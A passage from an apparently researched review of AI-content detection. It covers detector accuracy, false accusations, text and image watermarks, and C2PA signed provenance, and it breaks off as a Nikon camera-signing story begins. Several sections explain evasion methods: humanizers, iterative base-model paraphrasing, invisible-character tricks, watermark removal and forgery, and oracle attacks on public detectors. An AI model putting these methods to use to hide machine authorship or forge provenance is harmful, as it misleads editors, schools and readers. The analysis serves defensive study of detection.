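Most tests of evasion alter only the AI texts, but people also run their own writing through grammar checkers, translators and formatting tools. Shill and Nandi therefore applied the same eleven kinds of alteration to 720 AI documents and 1,440 human ones from RAID, a standard benchmark, and repeated the study on a second collection. They fixed each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of unaltered human documents. The table gives the RAID results for five of the nine detectors. "Plain surprise" is the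 average surprise without a baseline, and RoBERTa is a classifier trained on early ChatGPT answers.

| Detector | AI texts caught, unaltered | AI texts caught after DIPPER | AI texts caught after synonym swaps | Human texts flagged after adding invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 68% | 30% | 62% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 69% | 59% | 22% | 2% |
| Plain surprise | 21% | 6% | 9% | 98% |
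| RADAR | 24% | 21% | 16% | 0% |
| RoBERTa | 23% | 19% | 17% | 0% |

Shill and Nandi conclude that paraphrasing AI text once with DIPPER no longer hides it from most detectors. That is fair for the stronger detectors, but all nine caught fewer texts after paraphrasing, and the weak plain-surprise score missed most of the texts it had caught before. DIPPER is itself a language model, so it leaves its own traces as it removes those of the original generator. Binoculars' AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935. But DIPPER leaves the same traces on human writing, and Binoculars flagged 14% of the DIPPER-paraphrased human texts.

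Synonym swaps reduced detection more. AI text consists largely of probable words, and replacing some of them with less probable ones makes the text less predictable. Detection fell less for classifiers that respond to style, but they had caught few of the texts to begin with. A platform can't undo the swaps because it doesn't know the original words.

Invisible characters and letters from other alphabets change the tokens that a detector receives without changing what a reader sees. They made RADAR and RoBERTa stop flagging anything, human or AI, while the plain-surprise score flagged nearly everything, including all 1,440 altered human documents in the second collection. The usual test alters only the AI texts, so the score appeared to improve, with an AUROC of almost 1. Adding the same characters to the human texts lowered the AUROC to 0.576. With a larger pair of language models, Fast-DetectGPT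 did better on clean text but flagged 99.9% of the altered human documents.

These tricks also allow a reversal attack, in which someone tampers with another person's genuine writing to make it look synthetic. Shill and Nandi countered the tricks by deleting the invisible characters, replacing look-alike letters using a table of 47 pairs, and collapsing extra spaces. This simple cleanup brought the plain-surprise score's false-positive rate from 98.5% back down to 1.0%. A much larger official table of look-alikes worked less well because it also changed characters in ordinary documents, which caused false flags for four of the nine detectors.

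Cleaning a text before scoring it has almost no downside, so a platform has little reason to skip it. Paraphrasing a text before scoring it, to override an evader's changes, failed. It reduced Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on unaltered text from 0.95 to 0.81.

The choice of generator mattered more than the alterations for eight of the nine detectors. Binoculars separated ChatGPT's text from human text perfectly, but its AUROC was 0.430, worse than guessing, on text from one setting of an older model, MPT. The texts in both collections date from 2024 or earlier, and Shill and Nandi tested no commercial detectors.

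### What the detectors respond to

The text hardest to detect in that study came from base models, which have learned only to continue text, most of it written by people. Developers turn a base model into a chatbot by instruction tuning, which trains it to answer questions helpfully. Xu and colleagues found that instruction tuning creates many of the patterns that commercial detectors pick up.

Two versions of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, continued human-written passages from their opening sentences. GPTZero gave the base model's continuations an average probability of 96.7% of being human-written, and Pangram gave them 98.8%. For the instruction-tuned version, the averages were 30.3% and 17.1%. A second pair of models showed a similar gap. Nobody had designed the base models to avoid detection.

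Developers train base models to match human text, then train them to behave like assistants, which makes their output less like human text and increases the total variation distance (TV) between the two. The second step may explain much of detectors' success. If so, detectors that work well on popular chatbots could fail on a model without assistant training.

Xu and colleagues then built paraphrasers from base models and applied them to AI texts for up to ten rounds. Average human scores rose with each round on both commercial detectors, and the meaning gradually drifted. In one example, a news story says that London's police faced criticism in 2016 over photographs of crime victims. After ten rounds, the date is November 2018, and a police force that had called a scene "clearly inappropriate" now says it is "appalled". Both detectors scored the result as 100% human, and the language model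 the researchers used to grade meaning still gave it 9 out of 10.

Older methods did worse against the commercial detectors. StealthRL, a paraphraser trained to pass open-source detectors, gained little against GPTZero or Pangram, so an oracle attack on one detector doesn't always work on another.

Detectors also have trouble when a machine rewrites a person's work. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, took 1,800 human texts and had four open models write new texts on the same topics, rewrite the human texts, and rewrite their own. With a 1% false-positive rate, the two best detectors gave these results:

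| Text | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 91% flagged | 94% flagged |
| Written by AI, then rewritten by the same AI | 78% flagged | 83% flagged |
| Written by a person, then rewritten by AI | 31% flagged | 15% flagged |

A detector's score on the first row, which most benchmarks measure, is thus a poor guide to its score on the last row. Perrone and Romano note that the models changed the human texts more heavily than their own, so the gap may come from the amount of rewriting as well as from who wrote the original.

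Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, asked two 2026 models to rewrite 38 passages from US government publications in stereotypical AI prose, with long, hedged sentences opening with words such as "Additionally". Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT had AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39, so they tended to score the rewrites as more human than the originals. Wang and colleagues do not know why, though they ruled out differences in line breaks.

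### How well commercial detectors hold up

The best evidence that detection works comes from commercial classifiers. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three of them on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews, résumés and novels, and on matching passages from four leading AI models. Pangram produced almost no false positives or false negatives on medium and long texts, and its AUROC never fell below 0.9979, even on short reviews. It was the only detector that could keep its false-positive rate to 0.5% without missing much more AI text. An open-source classifier did about as well as guessing in most categories.

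They also ran AI passages through StealthGPT, a commercial humanizer. Pangram still missed few, while GPTZero and Originality.ai were more vulnerable.

Tests in 2026 support the low error rates on ordinary text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that neither Pangram nor GPTZero made a mistake on 200 human texts or on new AI texts. Epoch AI tested the versions of Pangram and GPTZero available in June 2026 on 495 passages that 99 established authors had written before 2022. Neither flagged any, though Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. Epoch AI then gave three leading models five passages by each author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram and GPTZero missed about a tenth of these imitations, and about a quarter of those in scientific writing.

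Those imitations involved no special software. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial humanizer, Undetectable AI. They took abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015 and used a language model to make three new versions of each, including one rewritten from the abstract alone and one written afresh from the article. They then humanized all the versions.

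| Text | Pangram flagged | GPTZero flagged | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages from before 2022 | 0% | 0% | Epoch AI |
| AI, simple request | 100% | 99% | Epoch AI |
| AI imitating an author's style | 90% | 89% | Epoch AI |
| Human abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% | Karr and colleagues |
| Human abstracts rewritten by AI | 64% | 38% | Karr and colleagues |
| Abstracts written by AI from the article | 97% | 84% | Karr and colleagues |
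| All AI versions after humanizing | 2% | 4% | Karr and colleagues |

A second detector would have added little protection against this humanizer. A journal that rejected every abstract flagged by either detector would still have caught less than 6% of the humanized ones. Layered triage that escalates only flagged texts would have let nearly all the humanized abstracts through without further examination.

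This is hard to reconcile with Pangram's success against StealthGPT unless results depend heavily on the particular tools and dates. A public leaderboard from October 2026, which Wang and colleagues analyzed, suggests that they do. Undetectable AI, which had defeated both detectors in Karr and colleagues' test, did worst of the 11 humanizers, with an average human score of only 13% across seven commercial detectors. StealthGPT averaged 60%, and WriteHuman did best with 96%. The two tests used different texts and sets of detectors, and the makers of detectors and humanizers can update their software without notice. Jabarian and Imas expected such an arms race and recommended regular public audits.

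### Humanizers alter the facts

Humanizing a text may damage it. Wang and colleagues checked whether numbers, dates, names and quoted phrases survived in the leaderboard's rewrites. Each of the 11 tools changed or dropped at least one such item in 35% to 65% of the documents that had any. Most of the changes were to phrases in quotation marks, many of which were sample wordings or terms rather than anyone's actual words. For numbers, dates and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%.

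These figures are rough because only 20 documents per tool contained anything to check, and AI systems rather than people validated the checking program. In one of those validations, about one flagged change in six was wrong. Still, the finding exposes a weakness in how others measure humanizers, since a rewrite with one wrong date can score highly on overall similarity. Leaderboards usually use overall similarity to score meaning, and Shill and Nandi did the same when they reported that synonym swaps preserved meaning well.

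Wang and colleagues also tested whether the tools that best evaded detectors distorted the facts most. They found a correlation in that direction, but it was too uncertain to establish the relationship. WriteHuman, the best evader, altered factual content in 65% of documents, but so did a tool with a lower evasion score, and Undetectable AI altered 55% while doing little to evade detection.

An editor can also check a suspicious article's names and figures against reliable sources. This can find mistakes that matter whoever made them, even after a humanizer has removed the traces of machine writing, but it doesn't show whether a machine wrote the article.

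A general-purpose model may also detect AI-written text that specialized detectors miss. Wang and colleagues used Jev, a model that gives a probability for each possible answer to a question, to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. On government passages rewritten by an open-source humanizer, its AUROC was 0.864, compared with 0.65 to 0.69 for four older detectors. But at its default threshold, it labeled 24% of the human originals as AI-written, far too many for its results to support an accusation.

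### False accusations

A student can lose a degree, or a writer a job, because of a false flag, so small differences in the false-positive rate matter. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* claims a rate of 0.004% on academic essays and quotes 0.51% from its competitor Turnitin. At a university that receives 100,000 papers a year, all written by students themselves, the first rate would mean 4 false flags a year and the second about 500.

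Independent tests are too small to confirm a false positive rate as low as Pangram's. Finding no false positives in 495 passages is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, or higher if a detector tends to flag the same author repeatedly. Larger collections are reassuring, however. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on essays from nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program, and it flagged virtually none from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much influence. They counted only high-confidence flags, a precaution any school could copy.

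The best-known complaint about detectors is that they wrongly flag the work of people writing in a second language. Liang and colleagues reported in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) that detectors flagged more than 60% of human essays written for TOEFL, an English test. Surprise scores could plausibly cause this, because a writer with a smaller vocabulary uses more common words, which are less surprising.

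The problem seems to be much smaller in at least one current detector. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who had taken an English test, more often than others. In the 2025 cycle, it flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. Since there was no such gap in false positives before ChatGPT, the difference probably reflects greater use of AI by international applicants. This evidence covers only one detector and one program, and it does not show that the older open-source detectors people can still download are free of the problem.

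Non-native writers face a more lasting risk if they use AI to translate or polish their own work. Karr and colleagues point out that the detectors flagged AI rewrites of human abstracts far more often than humanized text, so a policy based on scores alone could punish writers for honest use of AI and miss deliberate evasion. However, they did not study non-native writers directly, and they asked the AI to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes beyond correcting grammar. Translation alone can also trigger detectors. RADAR flagged 37% of the human documents that Shill and Nandi translated into another language and back.

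Whether these are false positives depends on the rule the writer was supposed to follow. If a school forbids all AI rewriting, Pangram was right to flag those abstracts, and Binoculars should have flagged similar texts that it missed. If the school allows AI rewriting, Pangram's flags were false positives and Binoculars was right. The score can't be used to tell who had the ideas, so Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts and revision histories and asking the author to explain the work.

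Karr and colleagues also found that detectors' flag rates varied by academic field. Among abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 27% in theology but 2% in chemistry. They suggest that humanities writing style makes false flags more likely, since long and academic words tend to raise the scores. But Pangram flagged none of the theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Undisclosed AI use is therefore at least as good an explanation, and nobody has checked how the flagged abstracts were written.

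Adding a human reader does not necessarily prevent mistakes. eSchool News (2025) describes a study that compared five people with long experience of AI writing against five detectors. Only one detector, Pangram, beat each of the five people, and it was right 99.3% of the time. Ordinary professional readers are less reliable. When Isley and colleagues asked admissions officers to judge whether essays were AI-written, the officers had an AUROC of 0.70, and GPTZero did not flag about a third of the essays they suspected.

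The officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, and the gap remained after Isley and colleagues adjusted for writing quality and GPTZero's result. The program did not use a detector to screen applications, so an applicant who wrote every word could lose marks without being accused or having a chance to respond.

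## Hidden watermarks in AI output, from SynthID to watermark removal

A watermark is a signal that a generator's maker adds on purpose, so a matching decoder can look for exactly that signal rather than the unintended traces that statistical detectors look for. The method works only if the maker cooperates. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that companies such as Pangram have to look for typical AI phrasing because they don't have the secret key to Claude's watermark.

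Watermarks should also be fairer to people writing in a second language, because their writing should be no more likely than anyone else's to match a secret pattern.

### Counting words on a secret list

In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed one of the simplest text watermarks, now known as KGW. Before the model chooses each word, a secret key and the preceding text determine which half of the vocabulary it will favor. Anyone with the key can reconstruct these halves and count how many of a text's words fall in them.

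A person writing without the key will use listed words about half the time. In a text of 200 words, about 100 should be on the list by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = 7.07. If the count is 130, then:

z = (130 − 100) / 7.07 = 4.24

Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high by chance. If rewriting halves the excess, leaving 115 listed words, z falls to 2.12. About one unmarked text in 50 reaches that score, so a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would no longer flag the text.

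Longer texts are easier to recognize because z grows with the square root of the length. If 65% of the words are on the list, z is 2.12 for 50 words, 4.24 for 200 and 8.49 for 800. If rewriting halves the excess in the 800-word text, z is still 4.24. The same amount of editing can therefore hide the watermark in a short comment but not in a long report.

Watermarking also requires that the model have a choice of words. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence naming Isaac Newton's most famous work. Only "Mathematica" is right after "Principia", so the watermark can't affect that word. Computer code usually has a weaker watermark for the same reason. If Claude only corrects the grammar of a human text, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detectable.

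### How SynthID marks text and images

SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks for text, images, video and audio. Anthropic uses a version of the text watermark for Claude. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes the text watermark as a tournament between candidate words.

In the simplest version of SynthID, the model draws two candidates for the next word according to its usual probabilities. The key and the preceding words determine a score of 0 or 1 for every word in the vocabulary, as if by coin toss, and the model outputs the candidate with the higher score. If the candidates are different words, at least one of them has a score of 1 three times out of four, so the chosen words have an average score of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for unmarked text. If both candidates are the same word, such as "Mathematica", the average stays at 0.5. SynthID runs several rounds with different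 scores, and its detector checks for a high average.

Across all possible keys, the model chooses each word as often as it would without the watermark, so readers shouldn't notice a difference. Google compared user ratings for nearly 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses and found no significant difference.

The image watermark uses two neural networks. An encoder makes slight changes to a finished image, and a decoder looks for them. The decoder gives a score for whether the mark is present and tries to read a hidden message. This message can identify the product or customer that made the image, or help recover a lost provenance record. SynthID-O, the version for Google's partners, fits 136 bits into an image of 512 by 512 pixels. Sometimes the decoder can still detect the mark when the message is too damaged to read.

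Because the encoder works on finished images, Google can use it with any image model. Google can also improve the decoder later, but it can't strengthen the mark in images that people have already downloaded.

Google tested SynthID-O against 30 kinds of edits, including cropping, compression and color changes. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the decoder recognized 99.72% of marked images under worst-case versions of these edits, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. Combining several edits at full strength reduced SynthID-O's detection rate to 98.06% and that of the best competing method to 55.96%. Google ran these tests itself, and they mostly cover changes that pictures undergo in ordinary use, so they don't show how well the mark survives deliberate attempts to remove it.

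### Rewriting a watermarked text

OpenAI announced a text watermark, textGrain, on October 5, 2026, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026) explains the watermark using the example of a model that is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Some keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70% and others lower it to 30%, so the average over all keys stays at 50%.

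*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, at a target false-positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. Rates for mathematics were substantially lower. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on December 2, 2026, reports detection rates of 91% to 95% for the company's new watermark at a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%.

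Light editing weakened OpenAI's watermark considerably. 樊 reports that replacing 10% of the words in 400-token texts with synonyms reduced detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% reduced it to 17%. If the detector's scores follow a bell curve, the first edit removed about 27% of the signal and the second about 63%. The loss is larger than the share of words replaced because the rule for choosing each word depends on the words before it, so each substitution also disrupts the detector's reading of the next few words.

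Paraphrasing does more damage. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested three text watermarks. Paraphrasing erased KGW and Unigram from every text in which the detector had first found them, and SynthID from 58 of 59. The experiment used a version of SynthID from MarkLLM, a research toolkit. Even before paraphrasing, this version detected only 20% of SynthID texts and wrongly flagged 5.4% of unmarked ones, so it is a poor guide to how well Google's own detector works on unaltered text. The paper also cites an independent test from 2025 in which SynthID's true-positive rate fell to 49.8% after paraphrasing and 23.2% after translation.

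*VOW* (2026) tested different watermarks and reached a similar conclusion. None stayed reliably detectable after either GPT-3.5 Turbo or the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna paraphrased the text. The paper's own watermark, also called VOW, had a true-positive rate below 10% in both cases.

*DualGuard* (2025) reports a more robust watermark, with an AUROC that stayed above 0.95 after synonym swaps in half the words, paraphrasing by GPT-4.1, and translation into Chinese and back. That is a good result, but an AUROC of 0.95 means catching only about half of the marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate, if the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width.

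Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes Claude's watermark, but says it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is reasonable if a person does the rewriting, though text rewritten by another AI, as in the *VOW* experiments, is still AI-generated. The second model might add its own watermark, but Anthropic's key would not detect it.

### Removing marks from images

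Researchers had good reason to expect that image watermarks would be removable too. Zhao and colleagues proved a limit in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, first released in 2023. It applies when a watermark changes an image only slightly and a generative model then rebuilds the image with some randomness. No decoder can do better than this:

true-positive rate ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + *r*)

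Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *r* is the size of the watermark's change relative to the random disturbance, measured in the model's internal representation of the image. If the two are equal (*r* = 1), a decoder with a 1% false-positive rate can recognize at most 9% of the marked images. A larger disturbance lowers this limit but can also change the picture more. The proof does not cover watermarks that substantially alter an image's content or composition.

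In 2024 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted a contest, Erasing the Invisible, to test how easily people could remove watermarks. The winning team reported removing 95.7% of them with a negligible loss of image quality. Teams knew the watermarking method in one track but not in the other. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) notes that attackers who know the method do better, even without its secret key.

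That paper also tested whether adding a second watermark can erase the first. It tried eight watermarks as attackers against six as victims, on two image collections, and found an effective attacker for every type of victim. This is worrying for defenders because it means ordinary watermarking software can be used to remove watermarks. The choice of attacker mattered, though, so the result doesn't show that any watermark will erase any other.

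*MarkNull* (2026) tested SynthID, Google's deployed image watermark. The researchers made 20 images with Google's Imagen 3, altered them using several attacks, and asked the Gemini app whether each still had the watermark. SynthID resisted one of the older attacks but suffered a "catastrophic failure" against more advanced ones. The researchers blame its design, which adds the watermark to a finished image instead of building it in during generation.

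This is consistent with Google's figure of 99.72%, because Google measured survival under a fixed set of edits, while *MarkNull* deliberately attacked the mark. But with a sample of only 20 images, even an attack that removed the mark from all of them might still fail on as many as one image in seven.

### What the impossibility theorem assumes

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, asked whether a better design could solve the problem. They define a strong watermark as one that an attacker with limited computing power can't erase without significantly reducing the quality of the output. They proved that no such watermark can exist, for text or images, if two assumptions hold:

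- The attacker can judge whether an output is a good response to the original request.
- The attacker can make random changes that often preserve quality, and enough of these changes can lead from one good output to almost any other.

The second assumption matters because a detector with few false positives must leave most good outputs unflagged. An attacker who keeps making changes and rejects the bad ones eventually ends up with something close to a random good output, which probably has no watermark. The attacker doesn't need to know the secret key or the watermarking method, and can use a weaker model than the one that produced the original.

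The assumptions are plausible for an essay or a landscape, which can have many acceptable versions. They are less plausible for a short answer that has to use particular words, but such an answer leaves little room for a watermark. Attackers can also be poor judges of quality. For example, the commercial humanizers that Wang and colleagues examined often changed facts or quoted phrases, so people who used them to evade detection may have ended up with mistakes they didn't notice.

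The theorem doesn't rule out watermarks that survive a specified set of edits, such as cropping and compression, or watermarks that are hard to remove because removal could take many changes. A watermark can therefore still catch people who don't try to remove it or who give up early. The theorem also doesn't cover forgery, so a company could in principle design a mark that is hard to fake even if it is easy to erase.

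### Forged and misleading watermarks

*SynthID-Image* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its image watermark, lists forgery and removal as an attacker's main aims. Someone who can put a false watermark on genuine media can carry out a reversal attack, making a real and embarrassing photograph look synthetic. The forged mark could also contradict the photograph's signed provenance record.

*DITTO* (2025) showed that text watermarks can be forged by training a model to imitate watermarked text, so that its own output carries the watermark. The attack succeeded first against KGW and then against SynthID, which works differently. The forged text passed the SynthID detector at rates comparable to genuinely watermarked text, and strengthening the false signal did not clearly reduce the text's quality. This is a serious problem for using watermarks as evidence of which company's model wrote a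 text.

*DualGuard* is designed to detect and trace such forgeries. In its authors' tests, its average AUROC against forged marks was 0.43 higher than KGW's, a very large difference. The tests don't show how well it would work against a forger who had studied it.

An image watermark can be easier to forge if the encoder is available. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* points out that whoever marks an image last can plausibly claim to have made it, because the new mark may hide or overwhelm the original.

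A watermark can also mislead without any forgery. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a positive result does not distinguish media made with AI from media only edited with it. If a newspaper uses Google's AI to tidy the background of a genuine photograph, the detector will correctly report that Google AI was used, and readers may wrongly conclude that the event never happened. Anthropic similarly warns that its text watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

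### Wide adoption, and why a missing mark proves nothing

In May 2025, Google reported that it had watermarked more than 10 billion pieces of content. A year later the total had passed 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio. By October 2026, according to Constantin, it was more than 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio.

Other companies have adopted SynthID too. OpenAI began adding it to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API in May 2026. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026), published on October 7, announced a public website that checks images, video and audio for marks from Google and its partners OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. Google says Apple will follow soon.

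Many generators are still outside this group. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) notes that Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal, and that TikTok has a separate detector for media made with tools from its owner, ByteDance. In July, Reuters found that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal.

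The website's FAQ gives two main reasons why an AI-generated file may show no SynthID mark. The model that made the file may not use SynthID, or may not have used it yet at the time. Heavy editing may also have degraded the mark.

Suppose that, on the platform with 100,000 files, 60% of the 2,000 synthetic ones come from generators that add a watermark (an invented figure), and that the decoder performs as well as SynthID-O did in Google's tests. It would flag about 1,197 synthetic files and 98 genuine ones, so 92% of its flags would be right, compared with 60% for the statistical detector in the earlier example. The other 803 synthetic files would go unflagged and make up 0.8% of the unflagged files, compared with 2% of all files before the check. This is useful for estimating how common fakes are, but it does not prove that any particular unflagged file is genuine.

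Even that reduction assumes that people making fakes choose their tools without regard to watermarks. If they all use generators that don't add one, the check won't catch any of their files, and the lack of a mark won't make a file less suspicious.

Open models are the main gap in watermarking. A company such as OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers, so users receive text or images only after the watermarking step. With an open model, users can download the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behavior, and run the model on their own machines. SynthID's image encoder works after the image model has finished, and text watermarks usually act on the choice of words, outside the model itself, so someone running an open model can leave these steps out.

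A developer could instead train the watermark into a model's weights. Gu and colleagues tried this in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), and the models learned to produce watermarked text without a separate step. However, the models lost the watermark when the researchers trained them further on ordinary text, which anyone with the weights can do. A legal duty to add watermarks could lead more companies to use them, but it would not remove the unmarked models that people had already downloaded.

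### Who should be allowed to query the detector

People who come across a suspicious picture need a way to check it for a watermark. But if anyone can use the detector, a forger can mount an oracle attack, altering a fake and rechecking it until the mark disappears. Thermoluminescence tests would have made similar experiments on pottery expensive, but a free website removes that obstacle.

An attacker can also use the detector's answers to forge a watermark, by checking whether it accepts the fake. A confidence score makes both removal and forgery easier than a yes-or-no answer does, because it shows whether each change brought the attacker closer to the goal. Withholding scores and limiting queries are therefore sensible precautions for a public detector.

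*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), recommends further safeguards before a company opens its detector to the public, such as several watermarks or unique keys. The company could then keep some of the keys out of its public tool. A forger who got a file past the public detector could not tell whether a private detector would still recognize it.

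Google limits how much people can query its detector. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the website has daily limits and that its terms ban bulk checking by software. Users must also sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and Google says there is no other way to log in (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). The website returns either "detected" or "not detected". For video and audio, it also shows which segments contain the mark, which helps journalists but also gives attackers more information.

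These limits slow attackers down, but someone with several accounts or enough patience can still make many queries. Keeping some keys private would protect better against such an attacker, because it doesn't depend on how often the public detector answers. The two approaches work well together.

OpenAI is more restrictive with text. It accepts applications for its textGrain detector only from researchers and expert organizations, and it has kept the tool off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Restricting access also makes oracle attacks harder, but it means teachers and editors can't check for the watermark. Anthropic has said it will soon offer a detection service that other software can use.

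Google's ban on bulk checks also affects honest users. A platform with 100,000 new files can't run them all through the public website, even though it needs a cheap automatic check with few false positives at the first stage. Without a separate arrangement with Google, the platform could use the website only for the few files that someone already had reason to suspect.

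## Signed provenance records, and valid signatures on misleading claims

Anyone can check signed provenance records with free software, as often as they like, because the key that verifies a signature doesn't help anyone make one. Watermarks, by contrast, often need a restricted detector.

The main standard for signed provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The group calls a signed record a manifest, or "Content Credentials" when addressing the public. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the first consumer camera to sign its photographs was a Leica released in October 2023. Many image generators and editing programs now attach manifests too.

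A forger is unlikely to break the cryptography. He can more easily get a valid signature on a misleading statement, much as the Greenhalghs used a real auction catalogue to support a false history.

### What a manifest contains

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera builds the manifest in five steps:

1. It records statements about the picture, such as the time and the camera model. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, calls these assertions.
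2. It computes a hash of the image, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the data, and adds it to the assertions. With a 256-bit hash, the chance that a different picture has the same code is about one in 10⁷⁷.
3. It puts hashes of the assertions into a summary called the claim, and signs the claim with a private key.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which an outside company or the manufacturer vouches for the key.
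5. If possible, it adds a timestamp from a trusted authority, so that people can still check the signature after the certificate expires.

Validation software recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and checks whether the certificate's issuer is on a list of trusted issuers. C2PA (2025) also keeps a list of trusted timestamp authorities.

If an editor later crops the picture in a program that supports C2PA, the program adds a new manifest and lists the original as an "ingredient". The file usually no longer contains the original pixels, so readers can't recheck the original and have to rely on the program's record that it was valid at the time of the edit.

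A valid manifest shows that the holder of a trusted certificate signed it and that the signed data has not changed since, but not that its statements are true. C2PA says this in its explainer, and Young and colleagues write that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer. The signer is usually a product, such as a camera or an app, because the core standard does not cover the identity of the person using the product.

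Even the guarantee that nothing has changed has exceptions, because the standard lets a product leave some data outside the hash, for example so that a photographer can remove a location later. In an independent security analysis, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) changed the location recorded in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, and a C2PA-approved checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. They could also replace timestamps undetected.

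Genuine records can also fail verification. An image from a pilot program run by Arizona's secretary of state passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates.

### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

An AI-generated image can carry a watermark that identifies it as synthetic and a valid manifest that describes only human editing. Each passes its own check, and a person who looks at only one won't notice the conflict. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, call this an "Integrity Clash" and propose reading the two together:

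| Manifest | AI watermark | Name for this state | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None valid | Not found | Silent zone | No evidence from either check |
| None valid | Found | Fragile provenance | Evidence of AI, with no record to compare |
| Valid | Not found | Authenticated content | The manifest is the only evidence |
| Valid, discloses AI | Found | Verified synthetic | The two agree |
| Valid, does not disclose AI | Found | Authenticated fake | The two conflict |

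They generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an open model, and marked them with Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta that hides 256 bits in the pixels. They then signed copies with two kinds of manifest. The accurate one listed an AI model as the image's creator. The misleading one listed a program called "PhotoEditor/2.0" as its editor and omitted the field that records AI origin.

Nemecek and colleagues describe the difference as the omission of a single field, which the standard permits. But the misleading manifest also made false statements by naming different software and replacing "created" with "edited". Their main point still holds, because the signature was valid despite these changes.

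The Content Credentials Verify website labeled the same image AI-generated when it carried the accurate manifest and human-edited when it carried the misleading one. Both times, the site also warned that it did not recognize the certificate's issuer, because the team had made its own certificate.

The full test used seven versions of each image, or 3,500 images in all. One version had neither signal, one had only the watermark, and one had the watermark with the honest manifest. The other four had the watermark and the misleading manifest, three of them after compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot. Reading both layers together classified every image correctly, including all 2,000 with conflicting signals.

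The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the test contained no hard cases. An image without the watermark should match about 128 of the watermark's 256 bits by chance, with a standard deviation of 8. The decoder required 192 matches, eight standard deviations higher. Every marked image matched at least 90% of the bits, or about 231, even after processing. Because both signals were so easy to read, classifying an image only required looking up the right row of the table.

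The 3,500 files were also versions of the same 500 AI pictures, with no genuine photographs among them, and nobody tried to remove the watermark. The test shows that software can find this kind of conflict when the watermark survives, but not how often it would on a real platform.

Nemecek and colleagues did not test the "authenticated content" row, the result a careful forger would want. Someone who removes the watermark, or uses a generator that doesn't add one, can attach the same misleading manifest, and no watermark will contradict it. The researchers call this arguably more dangerous than the conflict they studied.

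A conflict between a file's manifest and its watermark doesn't show which signal is wrong. Someone may have forged the watermark, or the watermark may reflect only minor AI editing of a real picture. A conflict is therefore a good reason to escalate a file, but not to condemn it automatically. Comparing the two signals takes little effort once a platform has both tools, and more files now carry both. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) notes that OpenAI pairs C2PA manifests with SynthID watermarks.

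### The Nikon camera that signed an AI image

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera with a firmware update on August 27, 2025. Within about a week, a photographer named Adam Horshack found a way to make the camera sign a picture it had not taken.

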